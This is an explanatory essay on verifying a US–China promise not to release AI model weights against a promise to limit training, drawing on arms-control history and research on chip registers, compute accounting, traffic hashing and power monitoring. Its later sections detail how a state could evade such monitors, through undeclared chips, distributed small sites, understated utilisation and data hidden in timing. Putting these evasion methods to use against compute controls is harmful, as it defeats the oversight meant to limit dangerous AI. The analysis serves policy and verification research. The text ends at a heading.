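# Verifying a promise not to release AI model weights, compared with verifying limits on training

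## The two promises, and what it takes to check a promise between rivals

In arms control, verification means judging from evidence whether another state is keeping its promise. The evidence comes from monitoring, which includes satellite pictures, seismographs, spies, inspectors, and declarations that one side can compare with its own observations. Rival states have used these methods to check limits on battleships, missiles and nuclear tests. The United States and China now lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and any agreement between them to hold back a dangerous form of it would raise the same problem of verification.

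The two governments could promise that nobody will publish the most powerful AI models for download, or they could promise to limit how developers train such models. The promise about publication looks much easier to check, because publication happens in the open and training happens inside guarded buildings. How true that is depends on what checking requires.

### Weights, training runs and open models

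A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer starts with random weights, has the model attempt an enormous number of examples, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the next attempt. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model or train it further for purposes the developer never intended.

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Engineers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 9 × 10^25 in a hundred days. A training run on that scale needs a large building with its own heavy supply of power and cooling, which is why people who want to limit training usually propose counting compute.

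Copying a trained model takes far fewer resources than training one. A developer can make a model open-weight by putting its weights on a public website for anyone to download. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers can use the model without holding the file. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite a July 2024 US government report which explains that users can change and run a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge, so the developer can hardly maintain its safeguards. They write that almost all Chinese models are open because Chinese companies want their technology widely embedded at home and abroad. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open models.

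### The promises as treaty clauses

A non-release commitment might read as follows:

> Each Party shall ensure that no one publishes, from its territory, the weights of any model above the agreed threshold.

A training limit might read:

> Each Party shall declare in advance every training run above the agreed threshold, and shall allow such a run only if the other Party can monitor it by the agreed means.

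The second text follows a reference case that Daley (2026) built in *Proving the Negative* to work out what a US–China agreement would require. A stricter version would forbid all runs above the threshold, but Daley prefers to analyse the milder one, which lets both sides keep developing and gives each warning of what the other is doing. He thinks even the milder version is plausible only while neither side expects a temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a state that did expect this would gain more from concealment than from warning.

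The threshold is the agreed line above which a commitment applies. Negotiators could set it in compute, measured in FLOP, or in tested capability, such as how well a model can break into computer networks. The words "ensure that no one" in the release clause make a government answerable for its companies, and perhaps for thieves and careless employees, whereas "no Party shall publish" would bind only the government itself. A ban on publishing also does not cover quietly giving the weights to a friendly state.

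### Where the talks stand

Neither promise exists. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. In September Bessent said he expected the next discussions to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described a first round of dialogue that took place while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

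Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a standing dialogue between the two governments and an agreement to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue after Trump's preferred name for AI, was to meet again by November. The White House and the Chinese State Council described both steps in nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces side by side.

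Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Officials expect another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on training or release.

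Some analysts think the two governments should not seek a limit yet. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay a technical exchange in which neither side trades concessions, and they warn that China would see any pressure on its open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. They disagree about whether the governments should seek a limit, which is a separate question from whether anyone could check one.

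### Five tests for a verifiable promise

The history of arms control supplies five questions to put to any such promise.

- Can a breach be seen at all? An outsider needs some trace: a flash, a tremor, a hull on a slipway, a file on a website.
- Can it be seen without access to secrets? Evidence that a state can gather from outside its rival's borders is politically cheap. Evidence that requires inspectors in a laboratory may cost more than the rival will pay.
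- Can it be told apart from permitted activity? A seismograph that registers a tremor has not yet shown whether the cause was a bomb or an earthquake.
- Is it seen in time to act? American officials have long applied what they call the Baker-Nitze test. As New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* explains it, the test does not demand certainty, but a state must be able to detect militarily significant breaches early enough to respond. Daley makes the same point about AI: if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has trained the model and copied it, they have "information, not a warning".
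- Can it be pinned on someone? In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. No state has ever admitted to it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests that governments or international bodies announced or reported, and leaves the 1979 flash out.

A promise can do well on one question and badly on another, as in the case of the 1979 flash, and there is no rule for combining the answers into an overall judgment.

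### What an inspector sees besides the breach

If *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is right, the question about secrets has wrecked more negotiations than any of the other four. The paper finds that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its good conduct could let the other side look. But the other side could also learn military secrets by looking. A workable deal must be transparent enough that a cheat runs a serious risk of discovery, and secure enough that monitoring doesn't give the watching state a military advantage. When the same visit would reveal both compliance and military secrets, there may be no level of access that meets both conditions.

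They work this out as a game between a state that might arm and a state that watches it. In each round the arming state decides whether to cheat. Cheating costs it k and succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. A deal without any inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, can hold when

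δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ is the weight it gives to the next round. The left side is therefore the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is close to 1, λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 20 and W − V = 40. The deal then holds if τ is at least about 6 percent. If W − V doubles to 80, τ must be at least about 28 percent. Detection need not be certain, but it has to be better when a successful breach is worth more.

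If spies and satellites cannot supply the necessary τ, the arming state has to open itself to monitoring, and the security condition then applies. Between the two world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors. A capital ship took years to build, usually in the open, and American officials considered it "easy to count and difficult to hide". The powers reached no such deal on air forces, because factories could switch from commercial aircraft to bombers and only inspectors could have told which they were making. Britain refused inspectors. Its Admiralty feared they would discover how far British stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called "the bareness of the cupboard".

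In Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service, and officials in Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he was protecting himself. The same office was responsible for concealing weapons and for his personal safety, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time.

Better-designed monitoring can sometimes ease the conflict. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anytime and anywhere, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Its negotiators moved to a narrower scheme with access to one production facility, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

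A promise not to release model weights resembles the battleship treaties at first sight, because a rival government can check a download page without sending anyone abroad. A limit on training looks more like the failed limits on air forces.

### Telling the forbidden from the permitted

Transparency conflicts with security more sharply for some technologies than for others. Daley draws on 2023 work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. Monitors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. A missile silo is recognisable from space and does one job, but a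 fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. States almost never reached an agreement on a technology that was both widely used and hard to tell apart from its civilian version. For example, starting in the late 1970s, Soviet and American negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but failed because many ordinary spacecraft could attack a satellite. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart. But because nuclear technology has few uses, inspectors in a power plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, so governments admitted them.

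Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the hopeless group. Daley is more optimistic about training, because a large cluster of chips is an industrial installation that draws power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. He concedes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking only whether a run had stayed below the threshold could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computers. He calls for monitoring that can show compliance without revealing such secrets, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this can work against a determined state.

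For technologies in the hopeless group, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules that restrict what states do with a capability but let them possess it. Observers then need to see only the effects of an act. The drawback is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage has happened. A non-release commitment is a rule of this kind, because it lets a developer build and keep any model but forbids releasing the weights.

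### How much doubt is acceptable

No monitoring system removes all doubt, and technology alone cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that the verification an agreement needs depends on political beliefs about the threat, the other side's aims, and the effects of a violation. In the first years of the nuclear age, the United States insisted that inspections must prove effective before any limits could begin. Around 1960, when the instruments had changed little, a group of scholars in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, proposed a looser standard. They considered verification by a state's own means adequate if it could deter significant violations or detect them in time to prevent damage to national security.

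Gallagher (1990) found in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that states agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted the accord and thought that workable checks would not cost too much. Agreement failed partly because monitoring between adversaries encourages spying and cheating, and partly because opponents of any serious limit deliberately made the technical difficulties worse. The article *The politics of verification* (1993) makes a sharper accusation about later American policy, that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw.

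Daley gives the example of a state exploding a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, which makes the tremor much weaker. The effect is real, but cheating this way would require suitable geology, a huge excavation and perfect containment. Opponents of a ban assumed the cheater would manage all of that and said that any remaining possibility of cheating disqualified the treaty. Supporters emphasized the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for an acceptable treaty followed from those claims.

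He expects the same quarrel over compute, where it could reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand closer inspection, which revives the fear of spying. A non-release commitment would raise a similar question, because governments would have to decide whether one leaked model in five years is a tolerable failure or the end of the agreement, and how long a state has to get a file taken down before its rival may stop complying.

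### The test ban of 1963

The nuclear test ban shows all this best, because negotiators spent five years trying to verify a complete ban and then settled for a partial one. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded hundreds of bombs in the open air, and fallout had become a public health scare around the world. That summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be verified. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, and nine out of ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

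That visit became the sticking point. American officials held that seismographs alone could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to go and look. They first sought 20 inspections a year, intended to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and later lowered the figure to between eight and ten. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain formally proposed seven, and Kennedy privately would consider six or even five. Nikita Khrushchev usually spoke of three. He withdrew the offer in late 1961 and returned to two or three after the Cuban missile crisis.

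The two sides also misunderstood each other. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections. The American negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten.

Nobody derived either number from seismology alone. Each was a judgement about how much doubt, or how many foreign inspectors, a government could tolerate. In July 1963 Khrushchev told the American delegation that their assurances about spying were like those of a cat that promised to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). His suspicion had some basis, as Burr and Montford note that American thinking about inspections was influenced a good deal by the hope of opening up Soviet society to what Eisenhower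 called "qualified observers". Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was, a fear similar to the British Admiralty's in the 1930s.

At that meeting he refused even a single inspection. The negotiators turned to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, and they finished the text in ten days. Each side could watch for breaches with its own instruments. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) later described the principle behind the treaty as banning "all tests that we could unilaterally detect".

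According to the agency's history, its staff had calculated by July 1965 that, thanks to better detection, three inspections a year would catch as much as seven would have caught in 1963. That closed the numerical gap between the two sides, but Moscow had by then withdrawn its offer and held that the obstacles were political. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected, arguing that inspectors could not visit the site of an undetected test and that secret Soviet tests could shift the military balance. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, considering the same capabilities, thought the United States should say publicly that it needed less inspection.

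By choosing to ban the visible act, the negotiators got a treaty after five years of failure, and it achieved its main purpose. Fallout dropped sharply, even though France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But testing moved underground and continued there for three more decades. According to the United Nations, three quarters of all Cold War test explosions took place underground. Kennedy had won the military's support by promising an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that once the mushroom clouds were gone, so was much of the public pressure for a complete ban. Diplomats finished one only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

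A treaty that banned publishing weights but not training would make a similar trade. It would forbid what outsiders can see and let the competition in capability continue inside the data centres, perhaps with less public alarm to restrain it. But a ban on atmospheric tests could survive an occasional breach, because the harm came from fallout that built up over many explosions, whereas a single upload can put a model in anyone's hands for good.

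Banning a visible act also did not settle what would happen after someone saw a breach. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests only if the radioactive debris stayed within the testing state's territory, but some debris from both American and Soviet tests drifted across borders. State Department officials identified Soviet "technical violations". According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism.

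## How a limit on training would be checked

Like an underground nuclear test, a training run happens out of sight and can look like permitted work from outside. An inspector who gets close enough to tell the difference will also see much that has nothing to do with the limit. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been working out how one state could still check another's promise to limit training.

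*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, divides the task in two. Monitors must confirm that a state has accurately described the computing it declares, and that no large amount of computing goes undeclared, whether inside a known data centre or at an unlisted site. In practice the search for undeclared chips comes first, because even a perfect check on declared sites would miss a forbidden run somewhere else.

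In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a treaty that would use these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and their treaty is much stricter than the arrangement Daley analyses. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover work that companies already do. The limits are low, but they are specific enough to help show what a check would involve.

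### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and, as a supplement, searching for secret data centres. Satellites can spot a large building with heavy power and cooling, but they probably can't show whether the computers inside use AI chips. A state can also spread one training run over several modest buildings.

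The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would need access to its factories too.

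Monitoring factories covers only new chips. Scher and colleagues say existing chips must be found too, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they become a small share of the world's total. A government can trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Its rival would observe the process and run its own intelligence operations.

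The draft treaty uses the H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, as its unit of computing capacity. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of these sets with their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until monitors had certified their destruction, so that a government couldn't report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site.

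Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips, compare serial numbers, and install cameras to check that nobody removes or swaps anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today. Inspections take a lot of labour and are not continuous, so cameras and seals have to cover the time between visits.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would show the maximum distance between the chip and that server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a determined state.

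The threshold determines how small a site the monitors must be able to find. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, but training uses only part of that, say 40 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. One chip then does 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, in a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on 1,000 chips. The table gives these times for sites of different sizes, along with Scher and colleagues' judgment of how hard each would be to find.

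| H100s at the site | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | Starts to become quite difficult |

A site small enough to escape notice can finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in a month. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run within a year would take a site that intelligence agencies would probably find. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police from outside a country, while policing a low one depends on how thoroughly each state has registered its chips.

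### Accounting for what the chips did

Once monitors know where the chips are, the operator of each site has to show that they aren't doing a forbidden run. Most proposals rely on compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of every job and the monitors add up how much computing the jobs used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes such audits for cloud companies, works out each customer's total as:

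compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A site with 20,000 H100s has 600,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. To show that no 10^24 run took place, the operator must account for all but 29,000 of them, or a little over 95 percent. The unexplained remainder is then too small for such a run.

The least reliable term in this calculation is utilisation. Suppose an operator runs a real job on 2,000 chips and declares that they worked at 40 percent of their peak, when they actually worked at 60 percent. The extra 20 points add up to 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. A check on the declared job would find nothing wrong, because the job really happened. Honest operators leave such gaps too. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job strictly needs. Baker and colleagues list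 two estimates as an open problem: how efficiently a given job could run on given hardware, and how much power it should then draw.

Monitors can confirm that a declared training job is genuine by repeating part of it. Scher and Thiergart credit the idea to several papers published from 2021 on. In one of them, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of each training run, with copies of the weights saved at intervals and the data, settings and random numbers the run used. A monitor picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the earlier one, and checks that the result matches the later one. This takes far less computing than the original run. The transcripts might also help match a published model to a declared run.

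Repeating the job requires the developer's code and weights, so it has to be done on computers that both states trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in a tense period governments might guard the code and weights as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The trusted computers should report only whether the job matched, but nobody has yet built a facility like this that could satisfy two rival governments.

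**Recording the traffic.** The operator must also be unable to change the record after learning which part the monitors want to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Inside it, passive optical splitters, which have no electronics that either side could tamper with, send a copy of the light in the fibre to a second detector. The gateway computes hashes of all the traffic, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters a single bit of the original. The monitors keep only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The operator watches the outgoing hashes through another splitter to make sure nothing else leaves with them.

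The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling out results in ordinary traffic, either in message fields that the sender may fill with arbitrary numbers or in the exact timing of messages. It would overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, and would even out the timing. The design aims to make the results of a hidden run useless by keeping them in the building, but does not directly prevent the run. This works only if guards and cameras can stop someone from walking out with a disk.

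Electricity use might reveal training without access to the code. Scher and Thiergart expected a state to defeat a simple power meter, for instance by slowing training by 20 percent so that it looked like inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. They suggested a stricter version, in which an inspector would review the code once while recording the chip's power use during approved work, and afterward would check only that new readings resembled the recording.

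*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe around the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of idling and inference, then disguised training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a separate test on a continuous recording, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

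The experiment used a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts tactics to beat the detector. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one type of disguised training, and the detector gave the monitors no warning that something was wrong. The method replaces continuous access to the code with one visit, but a state that cheats during that visit can cheat undetected afterwards.

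Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. This would hinder large training runs, in which each chip works on its own batch of examples and then has to share the adjustments it proposes to the weights. Inference needs much less communication between groups of chips, because its output is text. Monitors could check the cables and network equipment by inspection and camera without seeing any code.

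Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes. Sharing one round of adjustments means sending two terabytes, which takes about 11 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second. In a run with 100,000 rounds, communication alone would take two years. The same link could carry some 15 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second to customers, even with the 200 bytes of packaging that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for each token. Limiting links to this speed would still hinder some permitted services, especially those that handle images or video.

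**Tamper-evident hardware.** The remaining approach puts the monitor next to the chip. Seals and cameras can show that someone has opened a server. A more ambitious family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), places a secure processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the register, or control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with.

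Each state would have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in the processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance that a capable state has not hidden one. They designed their gateway so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

### What exists in 2026

Counting chips, keeping registers, installing cameras and cutting off the power need no new technology. If monitors cannot verify how chips are used, the draft treaty requires the chips to be switched off. Limits on connections could also use existing equipment, and Scher and Thiergart judged that they could be ready in less than a year.

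The less intrusive methods are at the stage of small pilots. Amodo, the hardware engineering firm that hosted the chip Kimpson measured, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips, as described in its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the startup's plan to fit verification devices to two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will then attack the devices, using its own test plan that Lucid does not review in advance, and the results will be published even if the devices fail. An attack by outsiders matters more than another successful demonstration because a treaty monitor would face engineers working for a state.

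The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose is still a design. They think a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a complete system along similar lines, also still a design, which would use network taps to capture evidence and isolated computers to re-run random samples. FlexHEGs are further off. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that they would take two to five years, and a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips.

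The think tank IFP wrote in August 2026 that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, and that most promising ideas had not become working prototypes. It concluded that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns.

### What random checks leave over

Repeating all declared work would take about as much computing as the work itself, so every practical scheme relies on samples. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 percent and n = 300, that chance is just under 5 percent. So if 300 checks are all clean, the monitors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the records are false. In a stricter example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks catch misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96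 percent confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of chips, so sampling seems to take little work even for a large country.

But 1 percent of a large fleet can do a lot of training. In a fleet of a million H100s, it is 10,000 chips, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in three days. Ten thousand checks that found no violations would put the hidden share below 0.03 percent, or about 300 chips, which would need about 96 days for the same run.

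These figures assume that the share of work the monitors find to be honest equals the share of chips doing honest work. This is true only if each record covers the same amount of chip time and every chip's time appears in some record. If the operator leaves 10,000 chips out of the register, no number of checks on the register will find them. Checks also miss understated utilisation, because the records are accurate but leave out some of the chips' time.

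The monitors also have to make the checks while the run is under way. If they spread 300 checks over a month, the 1 percent of chip time they cannot rule out amounts to 300,000 chip-days, enough for ten runs of 10^24 FLOP. With about 100 checks a day, they have a 95 percent chance of checking a chip used for a single run of that size before the run ends, whether it occupies 10,000 chips for three days or 300 chips for three months. In more than half of cases, they first check such a chip in the first quarter of the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, one check a day gives the same chance of detection.

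The number of checks is manageable, but it is hard to make each check trustworthy and get its result quickly. AI chips do not always produce the same output when they repeat a calculation, so a monitor has to tolerate some differences, and an operator can try to hide information in them. After a genuine mismatch, somebody still has to establish what happened, and a three-day run leaves little time for that. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours, and it lets them stop a run while they investigate.

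### Ways round the limit

**Undeclared chips.** If a state kept some chips off the register, none of the devices above would help, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave the problem aside. Verifiers would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory, intelligence work, and information from insiders. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, and they note that the first two are relatively simple and have precedents. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough for an intelligence service to notice if some of them left to work on a secret project.

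A developer could try to avoid monitoring by spreading training over many small sites. The draft treaty exempts sets of up to 16 H100s because one such set would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP under favourable assumptions. But 63 sets, with about 1,000 chips in total, could reach it in a month if they worked together efficiently. They would cost a little over $30 million at 2025 prices.

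Communication between chips used to take too long for a training run to be split across many small sites, but newer methods let each group of chips train alone for many rounds and synchronise only occasionally. In the example of the trillion-weight model, synchronising once every 100 rounds would cut two years of communication to about a week. The treaty bans networking small sets of chips to evade monitoring, bans research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and allows the 16-chip threshold to be lowered. A run spread over 60 places also needs more people and more purchases, any of which could reveal it. Even so, these methods probably weaken limits based on data centres more than any other development, because they undermine both the limits on connections and the search for large sites.

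Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Some advances come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold on its own. Negotiators can agree in advance to lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction brings in smaller sites, which are harder to find. The draft treaty also restricts research that would improve training methods. Monitors would have to judge what scientists are thinking about, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

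Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can pass on some of the stronger model's capability without copying its weights. Training the new model may take less computing than the threshold allows, but the developer needs access to the stronger model. If that model came from a declared run and its weights are private, its owner can restrict access and look for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions. IFP recommends that American agencies help companies do this. The owner loses this control if the weights are published, because anyone can then question a private copy as often as they like.

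**Capability gained after training.** Developers can improve a finished model with further training, so the draft treaty sets a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for additional training of models that existed before the agreement. This threshold would be hard to enforce on models that are already public, though large modifications still need large numbers of chips. Models can also perform better without new training when given more time to reason about each question. Daley concedes that a training limit does not control capability itself, but defends it as a warning indicator because a large run can leave evidence before the model is finished.

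Monitors can verify compliance with a limit on training more reliably than the limit can prevent dangerous models. They might confirm that every developer had stayed under the agreed threshold while some still built dangerous models. The fault would lie in the choice of threshold rather than in the monitoring, but a government that had accepted foreign inspectors in exchange for safety might not care about the distinction.

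### Why better monitoring can cost more

Daley argues that better monitoring, which each of these weak points seems to call for, can make an agreement harder to reach, because the methods that detect a forbidden run also reveal more about permitted activity. Repeated reports on total chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failure may show how reliable a country's computing supply is. Even a narrow report can become evidence about military plans when combined with satellite pictures and information about hiring and purchases.

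The states must also worry about what a rival could learn from stored records with the analytical tools available ten years later. If Kimpson's probe can detect training within three seconds, for example, it can also log when a laboratory trains and for how long.

A government that understands this will judge the risk of granting access by the most damaging inference it can imagine. That feeds the cycle Daley expects, in which fear of spying and doubt about compliance increase each other. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

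He proposes that designers measure what each device reveals beyond its intended answer, including when someone combines many readings. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Recent research has reduced such leaks, though only in six limited tasks. The hashes in Cankaya's gateway follow the same principle, since the monitors learn almost nothing from them until the operator produces the data behind them. A state can accept hashes more easily than it can accept a visiting engineer, though it would still have to let the other side's equipment into its data centres.

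### Who answers for a run

One clear advantage of a training limit is that when monitors find a run, the other party largely knows which government to confront, because a data centre stands on a state's territory, takes power from its grid and operates under its laws. Under the draft treaty, that government must report and halt any run above the agreed limits, and inspectors can return to check whether it has done so.

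Attributing a run is harder when a foreign company rents the chips over the internet, because the government hosting the run may not have known about it. Daley treats a run divided among several firms or countries as a separate attribution problem. But each part of such a run still takes place in a building whose owner has billing records and can name the customer, and the host government can order the building's power cut off.

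## Why a public release is easy to see, and what the promise leaves out

Monitors could start checking a non-release commitment with a web browser, whereas checking a limit on training requires getting inside data centres. This is because breaking a non-release commitment means putting weights where strangers can download them. The argument that such a promise is easy to check has four premises: outsiders notice a release because it has to reach strangers; watching for one needs no inspectors and exposes no secrets; the published file is evidence that anyone can test; and publishing looks different from the work the promise allows.

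The Beijing company Moonshot AI published two models in 2026 that test these premises. Moonshot's models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and the second of the two is the kind that two governments would argue about.

### A release has to reach strangers

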